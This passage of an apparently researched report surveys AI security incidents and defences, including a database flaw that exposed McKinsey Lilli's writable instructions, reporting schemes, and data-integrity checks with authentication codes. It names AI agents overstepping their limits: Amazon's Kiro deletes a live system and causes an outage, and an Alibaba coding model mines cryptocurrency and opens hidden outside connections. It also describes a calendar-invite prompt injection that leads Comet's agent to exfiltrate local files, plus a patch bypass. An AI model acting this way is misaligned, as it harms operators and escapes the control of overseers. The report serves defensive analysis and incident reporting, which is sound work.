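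If a program pastes a user's text into a database command, an attacker can write text that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers prevent this by sending the user's values separately from the command. Lilli's programmers did this for the values but not for the field names, which a user could also change. The database's error messages repeated these names, and over 15 attempts the attack program worked out how to retrieve real data.

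CodeWall says it could read and change the whole database within two hours, including 46.5 million chat messages and the instructions that told Lilli how to behave. An attacker could have rewritten those instructions to alter the advice consultants received. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) describes the flaw as credible but its claimed extent as not fully proven. A security director quoted by The Stack called the flaws "classic AppSec failures", meaning ordinary application security mistakes, but considered the writable instructions a new kind of risk.

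Chandrasekharan (2026), in *5 AI Security Incidents That Broke Things in Production*, describes three more cases:

- Researchers at Zenity Labs hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When a user asked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to accept the meeting, it read files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker's server.
- In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had to fix a small problem in a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. It deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Amazon blamed badly set permissions.
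- A model that Alibaba was training to write code began using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened hidden connections to outside computers.

In the fifth case, from the survey by Grosse and colleagues, employees who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. The sixth case is the altered phishing pages. The table gives a judgement of whether each measure would have prevented the harm or exposed the weakness beforehand.

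| Incident | Red team | Staff training | Several models | Data vetting | Ordinary security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's Lilli | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | Yes |
| Comet's calendar invitation | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Amazon's Kiro | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Alibaba's coding model | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Sabotaged labels | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
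| Altered phishing pages | Yes | No | Perhaps | No | No |

A login on every interface would have kept CodeWall's program out of the database. Program code that stopped the agent from opening local files was the restriction that worked for Comet. A second person's approval could have stopped Kiro, and Amazon has since required it for changes that AI tools make to live systems. Alibaba could have blocked outgoing connections from its training computers.

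Training is rated "perhaps" for McKinsey because the programmers evidently knew about the danger but protected only the more obvious place, as did many teams in the contest that Votipka and colleagues studied. A screening model might have noticed the hidden text in the invitation, but an attacker could have reworded the text to avoid detection. Screening wouldn't have helped McKinsey, because the attack bypassed the language model.

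Ordinary security would not have stopped the labellers, who had legitimate access. Having two people label the same items would have exposed many of the false labels, unless both were sabotaging the work. A second detector that checks the web address may catch altered phishing pages that a logo-based detector misses.

These six cases aren't a representative sample, and the missing safeguard is easy to name after an incident. Researchers caused the McKinsey and Comet incidents to demonstrate a flaw, and the Amazon and Alibaba incidents involved no outside attacker.

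### Why encryption doesn't make data tamper-proof

Participant B10 recommended encryption to protect against tampering. Encryption hides data from anyone without the key, but some widely used methods let an intruder change data without being able to read it.

Such a method uses the key to produce a stream of random-looking bits, then flips the data bits wherever the stream has a 1. To decrypt, the computer repeats the flips. If an intruder flips one bit of the encrypted file, the same bit is flipped in the decrypted file.

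Suppose the retailer marks false refund claims with the character 1 and honest ones with 0. Computers usually store these characters as

1 = 00110001

0 = 00110000

The two labels differ only in their last bit. An intruder who can write to the encrypted file and knows where the labels are can flip that bit for every claim. After the next retraining, the classifier would treat false claims as honest. With other encryption methods, changing a bit garbles part of the file, but the intruder can still delete records or restore an old copy.

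To detect changes, the retailer needs a message authentication code, a short tag that a program calculates from the data and a secret key. Before retraining, the program calculates the tag again and compares it with the stored one. An intruder without the key can't produce a matching tag for changed data, except by a lucky guess. For a tag of 128 bits, the chance of guessing correctly is

1 / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹

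The tag has to cover the whole dataset, because if each record had its own tag, an intruder could remove records along with their tags. The retailer also has to store the latest tag separately, or an old copy of the dataset with its old tag would pass the check. Authenticated encryption hides data and detects changes in one step, so B10's advice is sound if it means this kind of encryption.

A digital signature works better for data from a supplier. The supplier signs the data with a private key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key, so the retailer never holds a key that could be used to forge a signature.

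All of this depends on where the company keeps its keys. Encrypting McKinsey's disks wouldn't have stopped CodeWall, because the attack went through the application, which decrypts whatever it retrieves. Tags on Lilli's instructions would have exposed a rewritten version if the application checked them and the attacker couldn't get the key.

Authentication codes and signatures also can't detect poison that was added before them. If the saboteurs' employer had signed the finished labels, the signature would have been valid. Likewise, if a customer plants a chat before the retailer calculates the tag, the tag will be valid.

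Software packages and downloaded models have this problem too. ai-era.pages.dev's *Incidents Index* lists a compromise of LiteLLM, a package that programs use to connect to language models. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account and releases a malicious version, its hash will match the one on the publisher's page. The retailer could stay on a version it has already checked and wait a few days before installing a new one, but this would also delay urgent fixes.

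*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models and found about 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 software projects. Developers often used these models without basic checks of hashes or origin, and some had switched off the safeguards in their software.

### What the record leaves out

Companies notice some attacks more easily than others. Imagine 100 ordinary break-ins and 100 poisoning attacks. If companies notice half of the break-ins but only 5% of the poisonings, and make a fifth of what they notice public, the record will contain

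100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 break-ins

100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 poisoning attack

The many ordinary security failures in incident collections don't prove that attacks on models are rare, because the real detection rates are unknown. A reader of this record would think break-ins were ten times as common as attacks on models, but the gap may partly reflect how often each is detected.

Publicity also affects which incidents are recorded. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It relies largely on published articles, which favours famous companies and people who want attention. Its reports on the McKinsey case include CodeWall's own post. The database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation, as *Abuse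 Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) points out, so some of the incidents it counts aren't attacks.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a ranking of risks based on 6,639 records with one based on the opinions of about 29 practitioners. The practitioners' votes help determine a widely used list of risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.20 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so there may have been no agreement beyond chance.

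Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked only twelfth in the records. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend against it actively, so fewer attacks succeed. But 6,297 of the 6,639 records came from databases of software flaws, which are suited to recording bugs in particular versions of a program, not messages that fooled one company's chatbot. They also list flaws that nobody may ever have exploited. For poisoning, Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many cases their method missed, so they ranked it by the practitioners' votes alone.

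### Reporting a flaw that nobody can patch

The best-known of these databases is CVE, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. By custom, whoever finds a flaw tells the supplier first and allows an agreed time for repairs before publishing the details. This worked well for McKinsey. CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March, McKinsey closed the open interfaces the next day, and CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

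CVE also suits ordinary flaws in software that connects AI to other systems. Chandrasekharan reports that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI applications to outside tools, received more than 30 CVE entries in about seven weeks in early 2026. Its original specification did not require programs to authenticate when they connected.

Giving each flaw its own number works less well for flaws in the model itself. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to report AI incidents in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, and have since updated the proposal. They point out that almost every model has the same known weaknesses, so recording that another language model is open to jailbreaks would add little. An attack may also consist of a single input, and an attacker can produce endless variations, so numbering each one would soon overwhelm the people who review reports.

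Often no complete repair is available. Perplexity's first patch for Comet blocked the usual way of opening local files, but Zenity got around it by putting a different prefix before the file's address. An effective repair came 120 days after the first report. Perplexity could make that repair in program code, but a flaw in a model's parameters can't be fixed by just rewriting a faulty line.

It can also be impossible to prove where a flaw came from. If the retailer's assistant starts giving wrong answers, the cause could be a customer's chats, a supplier's data or the model it was built on. Sharing the evidence might reveal customers' messages or the company's own model.

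Bieringer and colleagues therefore want reports to focus on the weaknesses attackers actually use, and to describe the model, its purpose and its suppliers. A company that can't share its own model could demonstrate the weakness on a public one. They also suggest collecting harmful inputs and sharing them in batches, which gives developers time to prepare and spreads the work of gathering the data.

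The European standards body ETSI has adopted their scheme as the basis for a reporting standard. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but that duty wouldn't cover a retailer whose support assistant learned from poisoned chats.
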